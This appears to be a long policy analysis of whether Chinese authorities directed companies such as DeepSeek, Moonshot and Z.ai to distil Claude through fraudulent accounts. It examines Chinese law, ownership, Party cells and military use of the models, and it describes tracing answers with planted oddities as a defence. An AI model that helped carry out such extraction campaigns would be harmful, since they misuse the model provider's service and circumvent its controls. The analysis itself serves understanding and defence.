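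Distillation mostly brings information into China, but Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including some that involved police work and footage of military facilities. Chinese state security would have good reason to investigate this as a leak, and could demand the companies' records. Officials could then learn about the distillation even if they had never ordered it.

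The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or state security officers need data to protect national security or investigate crime, provided the officers have obtained approval under strict procedures. The law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. That ban would apply if an American judge ordered Moonshot to produce its training records, which is one reason outsiders are unlikely to see them, regardless of who directed the copying.

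### What developers must tell the regulator

Seven Chinese agencies issued rules on generative AI in July 2023. These rules may be the most likely legal way for officials to learn what is in a company's training data, though the rules have no direct connection with espionage.

A company that offers the Chinese public an AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. During an inspection, it must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and give inspectors the technical help they need. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. Under a supporting technical standard, developers should keep records of data they collect themselves and hold a contract or licence for data they obtain from others.

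If Moonshot answered such questions fully, the Cyberspace Administration would learn that some of the data came from Claude. This could be part of what the US agencies meant by "likely" government awareness, although they do not say so. Moonshot could also describe the data as "synthetic", which would be accurate but give an inspector little information. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their assessments. The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a developer could distil for months before it had to register anything.

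The same rules require developers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. An official who learned of accounts opened under false names would therefore have grounds to object. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese law requires companies to copy. However, a regulator who knew of the practice and did nothing would have chosen to tolerate it.

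### Two readings of Article 7

Three weeks after the intelligence law took effect, Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, argued that it moved citizens' obligations "from defense to offense". The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had required people to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law required them to help China's intelligence services. It did not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work".

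Because the law doesn't define intelligence work, he looks to Article 2, which ties it to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security and lists economic and social development among the interests it protects. That concept has kept growing, and by 2024 it covered 20 areas, including AI, according to CECC's *Governance* (2024), a chapter in the annual report of a US congressional commission on China. On this reading, a state security bureau that wanted American AI capabilities could call acquiring them intelligence work and require a company to help. The law also punishes obstruction without distinguishing it from a simple failure to cooperate.

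US counter-intelligence officials take the same view. In a bulletin, ODNI writes that the law creates "affirmative" responsibilities to give the agencies access or to collaborate with them. Tanner used nearly the same phrase six years earlier, so the bulletin is probably more a restatement of his reading than an independent one. In a closing note, the officials warn readers not to rely on the bulletin for legal analysis.

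Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, reads the text more narrowly. In a 2024 essay he doubted that the drafters of Article 7 meant to require people to take an active part in gathering information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since the penalties apply only to obstruction, and the agencies must work "in accordance with law", which means they must also follow other statutes such as the one protecting personal data. He takes the meaning of "intelligence" from Article 11, which requires the agencies to collect information about acts that endanger China and involve foreign organisations or people, so that the authorities can prevent, stop or punish those acts. Gu Bin, a law scholar in Beijing, similarly argued in the Financial Times that intelligence work under the law must be defensive.

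Claude's solution to a programming exercise is not information about a foreign threat to China. A company could therefore object that collecting such answers falls outside the law if Article 11 sets the limits of intelligence work, but not if Article 2 does, because better AI serves economic development. Daum's reading seems to fit the law's wording on collection better, but Article 11 does not state that its list is complete, and no published Chinese ruling appears to settle the point. The agencies themselves would make the first decision, in secret.

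The drafting history doesn't resolve the disagreement either. A May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text names only "organisations" and "citizens". Tanner treats the change as a concession, though he doubts that it gives companies much relief. Carlsson (2025) concludes in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, that legislators dropped the list so that the duty would cover every kind of organisation. A company is an organisation in ordinary language, so Carlsson is probably right about the effect, whatever the legislators intended.

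Chinese officials can disagree about such laws. DigiChina's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China's Cybersecurity Law* (2017) describes a dispute over rules for sending data abroad, in which some officials wanted strict limits and others worried about the effect on Chinese companies' expansion overseas. It warns American readers against assuming that the harshest reading would prevail. The dispute concerned data transfers, not intelligence requests, which Chinese officials debate much less openly.

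### The legal opinions for Huawei

Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, had a practical reason to settle what Chinese law requires, because several governments were considering whether to exclude it from their networks. In May 2018 it gave American regulators a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, the law firm that later wrote the guide to the Counter-Espionage Law. Zhong Lun's lawyers argued that no Chinese statute lets the government order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into its equipment, and that the National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.

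Huawei then hired Clifford Chance, a large London firm, to review the opinion. Clifford Chance generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. Huawei's promotional material called the result independent legal advice. But *Lawfare by proxy*, by the Czech China research project Sinopsis, quotes a disclaimer in the review that nobody should treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The paper also reports that Zhong Lun's founding partner was a deputy Party secretary.

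Other lawyers disputed the opinion's relevance. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, told the Financial Times that it was "disingenuous" to stress that no law mentions backdoors when the larger issue was how far Huawei must cooperate with Chinese intelligence work. Zhong Lun replied that the intelligence law does not compel "malicious activities", which would breach the constitution's protection of privacy. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said that Huawei "cannot refuse".

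Donald Clarke, a professor of Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote an analysis of the Zhong Lun opinion. In a note quoted in the blog post *Huawei*, he said he did not find the opinion convincing, though he acknowledged that his colleague Jacques deLisle largely supported Huawei's position. Clarke's main objection, which applies however Article 7 is translated, is that limits in a Chinese statute protect a company only if some institution will enforce them against the security services, and he saw none that would.

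Zhong Lun's argument would help an AI company even less than it helped Huawei. A backdoor would expose Huawei's own customers, so Huawei could appeal to their privacy and to its reputation with them. Distilling Claude would harm an American competitor and give the Chinese company a better model, so a company ordered to do it would have little reason to look for a legal excuse.

The two sides also disagree about whether the law covers companies abroad. Carlsson argues, against Zhong Lun, that nothing in the law prevents it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, and that a parent company can instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. This matters for distillation because much of the traffic runs through companies and servers in Singapore and Hong Kong. A parent in Shanghai that had accepted a request from the MSS would be very unlikely to tell the agency that the law didn't cover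 its shell company in Singapore.

### Could a company refuse?

The two readings of the law largely agree that a company would find it hard to refuse the authorities in practice. Daum thinks a company could hardly resist a direct request from the police or state security, even though the law's text gives it arguments for refusing. Carlsson writes that basic power relations and custom make it hard for companies to oppose the authorities, and that the 2017 law only confirmed an existing practice. The Cipher Brief article argues for the strictest reading, but it also describes law as meaningless as a check on a Party that places itself above it. If so, repealing Article 7 would change little, because officials could still withhold a licence, open a tax inquiry, detain an executive or work through the Party cell inside the company.

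Chinese companies sometimes resist officials on commercial matters. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give consumer loan data to a credit agency backed by China's central bank. Regulators gained more leverage over Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, when they halted its share listing the following year. Refusing a credit agency is also much safer than refusing the MSS, so the case doesn't show that companies could do the latter.

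But neither reading shows that a state agency asked for the copying. Article 7 has applied to every company in China since 2017. It applied to ByteDance while its founder barred researchers from distilling rival models, and to Moonshot and DeepSeek while they relayed requests to Claude. The law would be the same whether the MSS had commissioned all of the campaigns or none of them, so its existence isn't evidence for either. It does show that an agency that wanted the copying would have faced few legal obstacles.

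The law is much better evidence for decisions about risk than for the accusation that Beijing directed the copying of Claude, which is a claim about what has already happened. A Cipher Brief article argues that foreign governments can't tell which companies Beijing has called on and should therefore treat all of them as potential collectors. In February 2019 Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the European Commission, made a similar point about Huawei in remarks collected in HKU's *National Intelligence Law (China)*. He said that by the time anyone had solid proof of spying, it would be too late. A government choosing a supplier for its phone network can reasonably act on what the supplier might be made to do, and the US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about TikTok.

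### Data held abroad

Chinese leaders deny that they use these powers to collect information overseas. In March 2019 the premier, Li Keqiang, said that asking Chinese companies to spy would be inconsistent with Chinese law, and that China had not done so and would not. In 2020 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed international rules under which states would not use companies or individuals to obtain data located in another country without that country's permission. In March 2023, when the US Congress was questioning TikTok's chief executive, the foreign ministry said China had never asked companies to collect or hand over data located abroad in breach of local law, and never would.

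These statements are hard to reconcile with Article 10 of the intelligence law, which provides for work abroad, and with the convictions and leaked files that show Chinese agencies paying for foreign secrets. They also apply to distillation less than they seem to. The 2023 promise concerns breaches of local law, and no court had settled by July 2026 whether distilling a model breaks American law. The promise also covers data only while it is abroad. Once Moonshot has saved Claude's answers on a server in Beijing, the police or state security can ask for them under the Data Security Law without contradicting the foreign ministry's promises.

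### Following software flaws to the MSS

Researchers have traced information reported under one Chinese rule to an intelligence agency. Since September 2021, the rule has required companies that supply software or network equipment in China to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Each report must describe the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. The rule also forbids people to share unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker.

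A defender who learns of an unpatched flaw can fix it, but a hacker who learns of it can exploit it first. In 2023 ODNI warned only that the rule "may" give Chinese authorities a chance to exploit flaws before the public knows about them. In *Sleight of Hand*, a study published later that year for the Atlantic Council, Kristin Del Rosso and Dakota Cary, the China specialist who spoke to Uren about hacking groups, looked for the path that reports of such flaws would take.

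The industry ministry's platform passes reports of security flaws to China's national computer emergency team, which shares them with a group of technical partners. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partner lists included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), along with a security company and a university centre that had links to PLA hacking. An engineer who reports a flaw to the industry ministry, as the rule requires, may therefore be informing the MSS without dealing with it directly.

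The MSS also runs its own flaw database, to which private security companies contribute. Companies that want to be official partners must submit a minimum number of flaws each year, some of them critical. By setting this target, the MSS comes much closer to directing companies than it does under the general duty to report.

There is some evidence of what the MSS did with such information. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry had changed the publication dates of at least 267 flaws in its database, which hid how long it had waited to publish them. Recorded Future had earlier linked such delays to flaws that Chinese hackers were using. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first year of the new reporting rule. Neither company traced a single flaw from a manufacturer's report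 to a break-in, so how the ministry gets these reports is better documented than what it does with them.

The Cybersecurity Law appears to forbid the MSS from hacking foreign targets with flaws that companies reported for repair. Under Article 32, in CSET's translation, officials may use information they obtain while protecting networks only to protect networks. If the MSS uses the flaws for hacking anyway, the law has not stopped it, which supports Clarke's scepticism about such written limits.

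The authorities have enforced the reporting system against Alibaba. In November 2021 one of its cloud engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software around the world, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. The next month Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. It is debatable whether the two-day rule applied, since Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, but the ministry punished the company anyway, and publicly enough for other companies to notice.

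### What a similar trail for distilled data would look like

Nothing comparable has surfaced for the answers that Chinese companies collect from American models. The generative AI rules require developers to describe their training data to a regulator during an inspection, not to hand it over, and no published rule requires them to send it to the security services.

Investigators could start looking for evidence where Cary and Del Rosso did, on official platforms and in lists of partners. One piece of evidence would be a notice requiring developers to deposit training data with a state body. Another would be a list of that body's partners that included the MSS or a PLA institute. A penalty like Alibaba's, but for withholding distilled data, would show that officials enforced the requirement.

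American labs could check for themselves whether their models' answers are being used to train models for Chinese security agencies. Anthropic could give suspicious accounts answers with harmless oddities, such as an unusual variable name in one kind of program, and record which account received each one. If the same oddities later appeared in a model that a Chinese company had built only for a security agency, Anthropic could trace them to those accounts.
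An agency could also have got the oddities by downloading a publicly available model that contained them.

Even a complete trail of this kind might not show that the state directed the copying, because it could start with the companies. They find flaws in their own products as part of ordinary business, and the reporting rule then requires them to tell the state. To show direction, a trail would have to start with an agency requiring companies to collect answers from Claude or GPT-5, for example through quotas like the MSS database's annual minimums.

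## Ownership, Party cells and state money

Chinese law puts the same duties on all six companies that the US agencies accuse, but the companies differ in who owns them and how much state money they have taken. A state shareholder with a board seat could hear about a distillation campaign, press for it or object to it. Officials can also influence companies in which the state owns no shares, because these companies have Communist Party organisations inside them and need official permission for many things they do.

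### DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. According to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026), its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports.

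State investors provided 2 per cent of the money DeepSeek raised in June, but 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan it had raised by October. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The state investors in October included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and CITIC Securities.

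State investors own far less than 27 per cent of DeepSeek, because that figure is their share of one funding round. The October investors together hold 17.3 per cent of the company, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If state investors own 27 per cent of that stake, they own about 4.7 per cent of DeepSeek. Their June investment adds a fraction of a percentage point. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each invested more than any state investor.

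In DeepSeek's June funding round, every outside investor, including Tencent, gave up its votes except the national AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan. The fund can't outvote Liang, but it could have much more influence than its shareholding implies if it also negotiated a right to inspect DeepSeek's training data or approve its plans. No such right is publicly known.

State shareholders also invested too late to explain how the copying began. The US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation from late 2024, when High-Flyer was funding the company. Anthropic's July 2026 count falls between the two funding rounds, when the state's stake was well under 1 per cent.

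Chinese leaders were interested in DeepSeek long before the state invested. Liang spoke at a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and four weeks later he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors who wanted to meet the company. These reports suggest that officials wanted to keep DeepSeek's knowledge and people in China. They also make it more likely that someone in government knew the company well enough to learn how it trained its models, but they contain nothing about distillation.

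### Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax both listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so more is public about their owners. Two professors at Tsinghua, a state university in Beijing, founded Z.ai in 2019. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) names Tang Jie, one of the founders, and Liu Debing, the chairman, as the key controlling shareholders. etnet's *Company Information* puts Liu's holding at 20.82 per cent when the company listed.

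Between March and July 2025, local state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai agreed to invest about 2.8 billion yuan in Z.ai. That is roughly a third of the 8.3 billion yuan the company raised before its listing, according to the investment platform Webull. They probably own less than a third of the company, because later investors usually pay more per share.

OpenAI said in June 2025 that Z.ai had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment. But the 8.3 billion yuan that Z.ai raised by selling shares to all its investors, including private ones, is only about $1.2 billion. OpenAI either counted something other than share purchases, such as contracts or promised money, or overstated the figure.

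Finterra's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, not for distillation. Z.ai is the only one of the six whose main business is on the list.

Z.ai, which is listed under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas, described the architecture of its GLM models as "self-developed" in its March 2026 annual results. An architecture is the design of a model's network. A company can design its own and still train the model on answers from another company's model, so the statement is compatible with Anthropic's accusation that Z.ai collected Claude's reasoning.

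MiniMax has much less state money. Before its listing, funds linked to China Life and to the state-backed investment bank CICC held about 1.5 per cent of its shares but only about 0.4 per cent of the votes, because each of the founders' shares carries ten votes. The founder, Yan Junjie, had about 28 per cent of the shares and 75 per cent of the votes. Alibaba owned 13.7 per cent of the shares but had less than 4 per cent of the votes, although Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* calls it one of the controlling shareholders. In August 2026 MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* still described the company as "controlled through weighted voting rights".

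MiniMax has also warned investors that a successful legal claim over its training data could force it to remove the data and retrain its models. In this general warning about intellectual property, MiniMax didn't say how much of the data came from Claude.

### Moonshot, StepFun and Alibaba

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua, and its best-known investors are private. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot for about $800 million. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced that share.

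StepFun has closer ties to local government. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded it in Shanghai in 2023, and the city's state-owned investment company led a large funding round the following year. When StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026, the investors included China Life and funds belonging to two Shanghai districts. StepFun has not published how much of the company they own.

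Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. A partnership of its senior managers can nominate most of the board, and no state body is known to hold a large stake in the group. The state has used its power over Alibaba in other ways. It stopped the listing of Alibaba's finance affiliate in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market position.

Alibaba also owns shares in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, and Tencent has invested in all five start-ups. Some American accounts treat these companies' similar methods as a sign of coordination. If the companies did coordinate, shared investors are at least as plausible a channel as a ministry. But there is no evidence that Alibaba passed on distillation methods, and MiniMax says Alibaba has no part in its daily management.

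### What a Party cell can do

Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations in companies and requires companies to support their activities. Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more Party members should have such an organisation. The five start-ups hire heavily from China's best universities, where many students join the Party, so each almost certainly employs at least three members. Alibaba has had a Party committee since 2008.

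The Party constitution gives Party organisations different powers in state-owned and private companies. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major questions. In a private company, the Party organisation carries out Party policy, guides and monitors the company's compliance with the law, and leads the trade union. These private-company powers do not authorise a Party cell at Moonshot to choose the company's training data.

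The cell can still matter informally. Its secretary is often a senior manager, who may meet local officials regularly and bring their wishes back to the company. The secretary could also tell officials about distillation campaigns, which the US agencies think officials probably know about. But the company's managers can also run the cell for their own purposes, especially if the founder chooses the secretary.

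Nearly every large Chinese company has a Party cell, so the presence of one is not evidence that the state directed distillation. The Party reported that 73 per cent of private companies had a cell at the end of 2017. Minutes in which a cell discussed collecting Claude's answers would be evidence, as would a message from a district Party committee asking the cell to collect them.

### Golden shares

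A golden share is a small stake with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that an entity under the same regulator had taken 1 per cent of a digital media subsidiary of Alibaba in Guangzhou.

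Both subsidiaries distribute news or video, so the purpose was probably to control content. A director at ByteDance could still learn about other parts of the business. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned distillation, so having a state director evidently did not lead the company to start copying.

There is no publicly known golden share in the part of Alibaba that develops Qwen or in any of the five start-ups. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek comes closest, because it is small and kept its voting rights when other stakes did not.

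### Subsidies and permissions

Many local governments issue vouchers that cover part of what AI companies pay to rent chips. In July 2025 Shanghai, where MiniMax and StepFun are based, announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan, including 600 million for computing power and 100 million for training data. A company could use the computing vouchers to train a model on Claude's answers without the city knowing. If the city had approved a data voucher to buy conversations with Claude from a vendor, that would be stronger evidence of its involvement, but no such purchase is known.

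Officials can also attach conditions to a subsidy to encourage a particular method. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. A voucher that companies could spend only on transfer stations would similarly show that officials were encouraging distillation.

Companies also need permission to raise money on a stock exchange. A Chinese company that wants to list abroad has to file its plans with the securities regulator, which can delay them. Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, now wants a second listing, in Shanghai, and has told shareholders that this requires approval from both the regulator and the exchange. The Beijing city government celebrated the Hong Kong listing in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). A company that needs these approvals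 has good reason to avoid annoying officials and to guess what would please them.

China used several of these powers against Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. The Commerce Ministry announced a review in January, and in March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. That month Bloomberg reported that officials had told Moonshot, StepFun and other companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it.

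Officials have given companies instructions about chips too. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Chinese agencies clearly do direct private AI companies, then. In each of these cases they were trying to keep technology in China or reduce the country's dependence on American suppliers. An order to copy Claude would serve the wider goal of catching up, but it would also make Chinese companies depend on an American service that could cut them off.

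### From leverage to direction

The best general argument for state direction is based on the Party's power rather than on any document. In *Red Lines*, a study for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that China's Leninist system "tolerates no autonomous power centers" and has erased the boundary between the Party and private business. The Party regards AI as essential to its military, its economy and its control of society. Remler writes that no Chinese company has the "legal basis or political space to refuse when the ...", and concludes that any company can serve as an instrument of state power.

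Much of this argument is convincing. If the MSS asked DeepSeek for Claude's answers on software flaws, Liang would probably provide them, regardless of his voting share. Private ownership therefore does not prove that the state was not involved. A request might also leave few traces, because an official who can block a listing may not need to put a threat in writing.

But Remler's claim about refusal applies only "when the party asks", and the dispute is about whether it asked. Elsewhere he attributes the copying to the Party directly, writing that it seeks advantage "in software through adversarial distillation". His argument about Party control makes that possible but doesn't show that it happened. If the Party could order companies to copy the models, it could also order them to stop, so its power alone isn't evidence either way about whether it directed the copying. If officials knew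 about the copying, though, that power makes it more likely that they tolerated it than that they were unable to stop it.

ByteDance and Alibaba are both subject to the Party's power, so that power also can't explain why they behaved so differently. The cause must be something that differs between them, such as their founders' preferences, their budgets or how far behind their models were.

Companies also depart from official wishes more often than total state control would allow. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for its next model. DeepSeek tried, ran into repeated technical failures and trained the model on Nvidia chips instead. Remler himself acknowledges that "practical friction" slows the military's adoption of civilian AI. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of models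 whose weights are free to download, concludes that government support contributed substantially to China's success but was not the only cause. It counts more than a dozen organisations releasing such models, from start-ups to university laboratories, each with its own commercial strategy.

Journalists found out about the instructions on chips, foreign investment and travel, in some cases within weeks and from people who knew of private conversations with officials. An order to all six companies to distil American models would have involved many more engineers and managers over nearly two years, and someone would probably have talked. The lack of such a leak is moderate evidence against a general order, but much weaker evidence against a secret request to one company, especially from a security agency, since anyone who leaked it could go to prison.

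### State money and the amount of copying

If state investors were pushing companies to copy, one might expect the companies with the most state money to copy the most. The table ranks the companies roughly by how important their state investors seem, from most to least. The Claude figures are Anthropic's most recent.

| Company | Who runs or controls it | State investment | Claude exchanges | US trade blacklist |
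| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StepFun | Managers; voting shares unpublished | Shanghai state funds among main backers | No count published | Not listed |
| Z.ai | Tang Jie and Liu Debing | Four cities' funds; total share unclear | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Listed January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 5% since October 2026 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Listing approved but held back |
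| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | At least 1.5% before listing | Over 13 million, period not stated | Not listed |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | No large stake known | Over 23 million in three months | Not listed |
| Alibaba | Partnership of senior managers | No large stake known | Over 151 million in three months | Singapore subsidiary only |

The published counts cover five of the six companies and don't fit that prediction. Alibaba has no known large state shareholder and by far the highest count, while Z.ai has the most prominent state backers of the five and the lowest count.

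This pattern could easily be due to chance. If state money had no effect on copying, the company with the most state backing would still come last among five companies one time in five. Alibaba is also much larger than the start-ups and would need more data for its many models. StepFun, which also has prominent state backers, can't be ranked, and it may have copied mainly from American companies that have not published counts.

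The ranking also depends on the measure and the dates used. DeepSeek's daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average, although Moonshot's total was higher, and Z.ai's daily rate was close to Moonshot's. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Washington think tank SCSP, uses the counts from February and June, in which DeepSeek ranks last of four companies.

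A larger problem is that all six are on the list because US agencies accused them of copying. To find out whether state ownership makes copying more likely, researchers would also have to look at developers that nobody has accused. China Telecom, for example, is state-owned and trains its own language models, but neither Anthropic nor the US agencies named it. The easiest way for a government to run a distillation programme would be through a company it already owned. But China Telecom may have distilled American models unnoticed, or its own models may be too weak for American investigators to care how it trains them.

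## Military and police use of the models

There is good evidence that China's armed forces and police use DeepSeek's models, which they can do without owning shares in the company. Many American accounts treat this use as a sign that the state was behind the copying of American models. People also confuse it with a separate finding that researchers at Chinese military institutions have trained their own small models on answers from OpenAI's models or Claude.

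Reuters reported the separate finding in August 2026 and attributed the copying to "Chinese military researchers". SiliconANGLE's summary of the Reuters report, *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), attributed it to "Chinese artificial intelligence firms" instead. A reader of the summary could conclude that DeepSeek or Moonshot had copied Claude for the army, which Reuters had not reported.

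### Who sells AI to the PLA

Military-civil fusion, a policy that dates from 2007, is meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and to open military contracts to civilian companies. Sunny Cheung (2026), a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the policy "dissolves the boundary between civilian laboratories and the defense establishment".

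*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's CSET, collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The study identified 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243, or almost three-quarters, reported no state ownership.

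The companies that reported no state ownership won more contracts than state-owned firms but received much less money, $100.8 million against $242.9 million. The average contract for a state-owned firm was over four times as large. The researchers relied on what companies say about themselves, and they think many of the 243 almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, is an example of how military-civil fusion can work. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016. Two regional governments invested in it, and it sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. But McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy explains the growing role of such companies in general.

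The study covers contracts that drew bids from 3,789 organisations, most of which won nothing. An army that advertises for suppliers and compares their offers is acting as a customer, but it also instructs the winner, so a contract to build a model from Claude's answers would be state direction. The study describes contracts for things like drones, speech recognition and combat simulators, and none of the private suppliers it profiles is among the six companies that US agencies accuse of distillation. However, it leaves out classified contracts, and its data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

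### Requests that name DeepSeek

In 2025 PLA units began asking for DeepSeek by name. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

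*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describes some of these requests in more detail. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A unit in Anhui province wanted a practice range for cyber operations that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

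A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. If so, the laboratory wanted to use a largely American model that Meta had released for free.

Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products in the documents it reviewed, or verify a Chinese university's claim that its DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. One supplier, the 266-person company Shanxi 100 Trust, won one of the PLA's largest contracts for DeepSeek tools. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military contracts for a year for submitting false bidding documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of an article in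 The Diplomat.

PLA specialists disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Aircraft designers and researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have argued for adopting it. Specialists at an artillery and air defence academy object that R1 is too large for small drones and that V3, though better suited to them, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. These objections point to models designed for other customers, because the PLA would probably have asked for something that fitted its equipment better if it had commissioned them.

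The timing is also consistent with the PLA choosing an existing product. US agencies say DeepSeek began distilling American models in late 2024. The dated PLA requests for DeepSeek in these studies are from 2025 or later, after the company had released R1. None of the requests quoted in the studies is for a supplier to distil an American model.

### Using a model without its maker

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and R1's licence does not require users to pay the company or tell it how they use the model. A contractor can download the weights, copy them onto a PLA server with no internet connection and train the model further on military documents. DeepSeek would not see the questions put to the model, and might never learn that it had a military user.

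Chinese companies have civilian reasons to publish weights. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how open models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. The PLA benefits from the same access. According to QOSHE's article, contractors compete on how quickly they can adapt a model, because anyone can download the model itself.

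Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, to build intelligence tools. The PLA's use of a DeepSeek model does not alone show that Beijing directs DeepSeek, any more than its use of a Meta model shows that Beijing directs Meta.

Direct help from DeepSeek to the military would be more informative. The State Department official who accused the company in June 2025 said it had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, according to another Reuters report in Taipei Times (2025). Even if true, this would not show who decided how DeepSeek trained its models.

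Open weights also give the PLA less reason to order copying. If Moonshot distils Claude to win customers and then publishes the resulting model, the PLA can use it for free. It would need to give instructions only if it wanted something the companies weren't already pursuing, such as a skill with no commercial use or a model that nobody else could have.

#### Which companies have military ties

SCSP's October 2026 report sorted four of the accused companies by their ties to the state. It found documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The evidence on Moonshot may be stronger, since one of the customers whose requests it relayed to Claude was probably affiliated with the PLA.

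SCSP's categories don't match the amount of copying. Moonshot, with indirect ties, had the second-highest total in Anthropic's September figures, ahead of DeepSeek. The PLA's preference for DeepSeek is probably due more to R1's fame than to copying. SCSP also publishes a diagram of the route from an American model, through a transfer station and a Chinese developer, to "state systems", but warns that it is "not a traced chain for every model".

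#### The propaganda unit and GoLaxy

One case seems to connect DeepSeek to a military unit. CNAS writes that PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with "a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered AI system". The firm is not DeepSeek. CNAS cites a New York Times report about a company called GoLaxy. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010.

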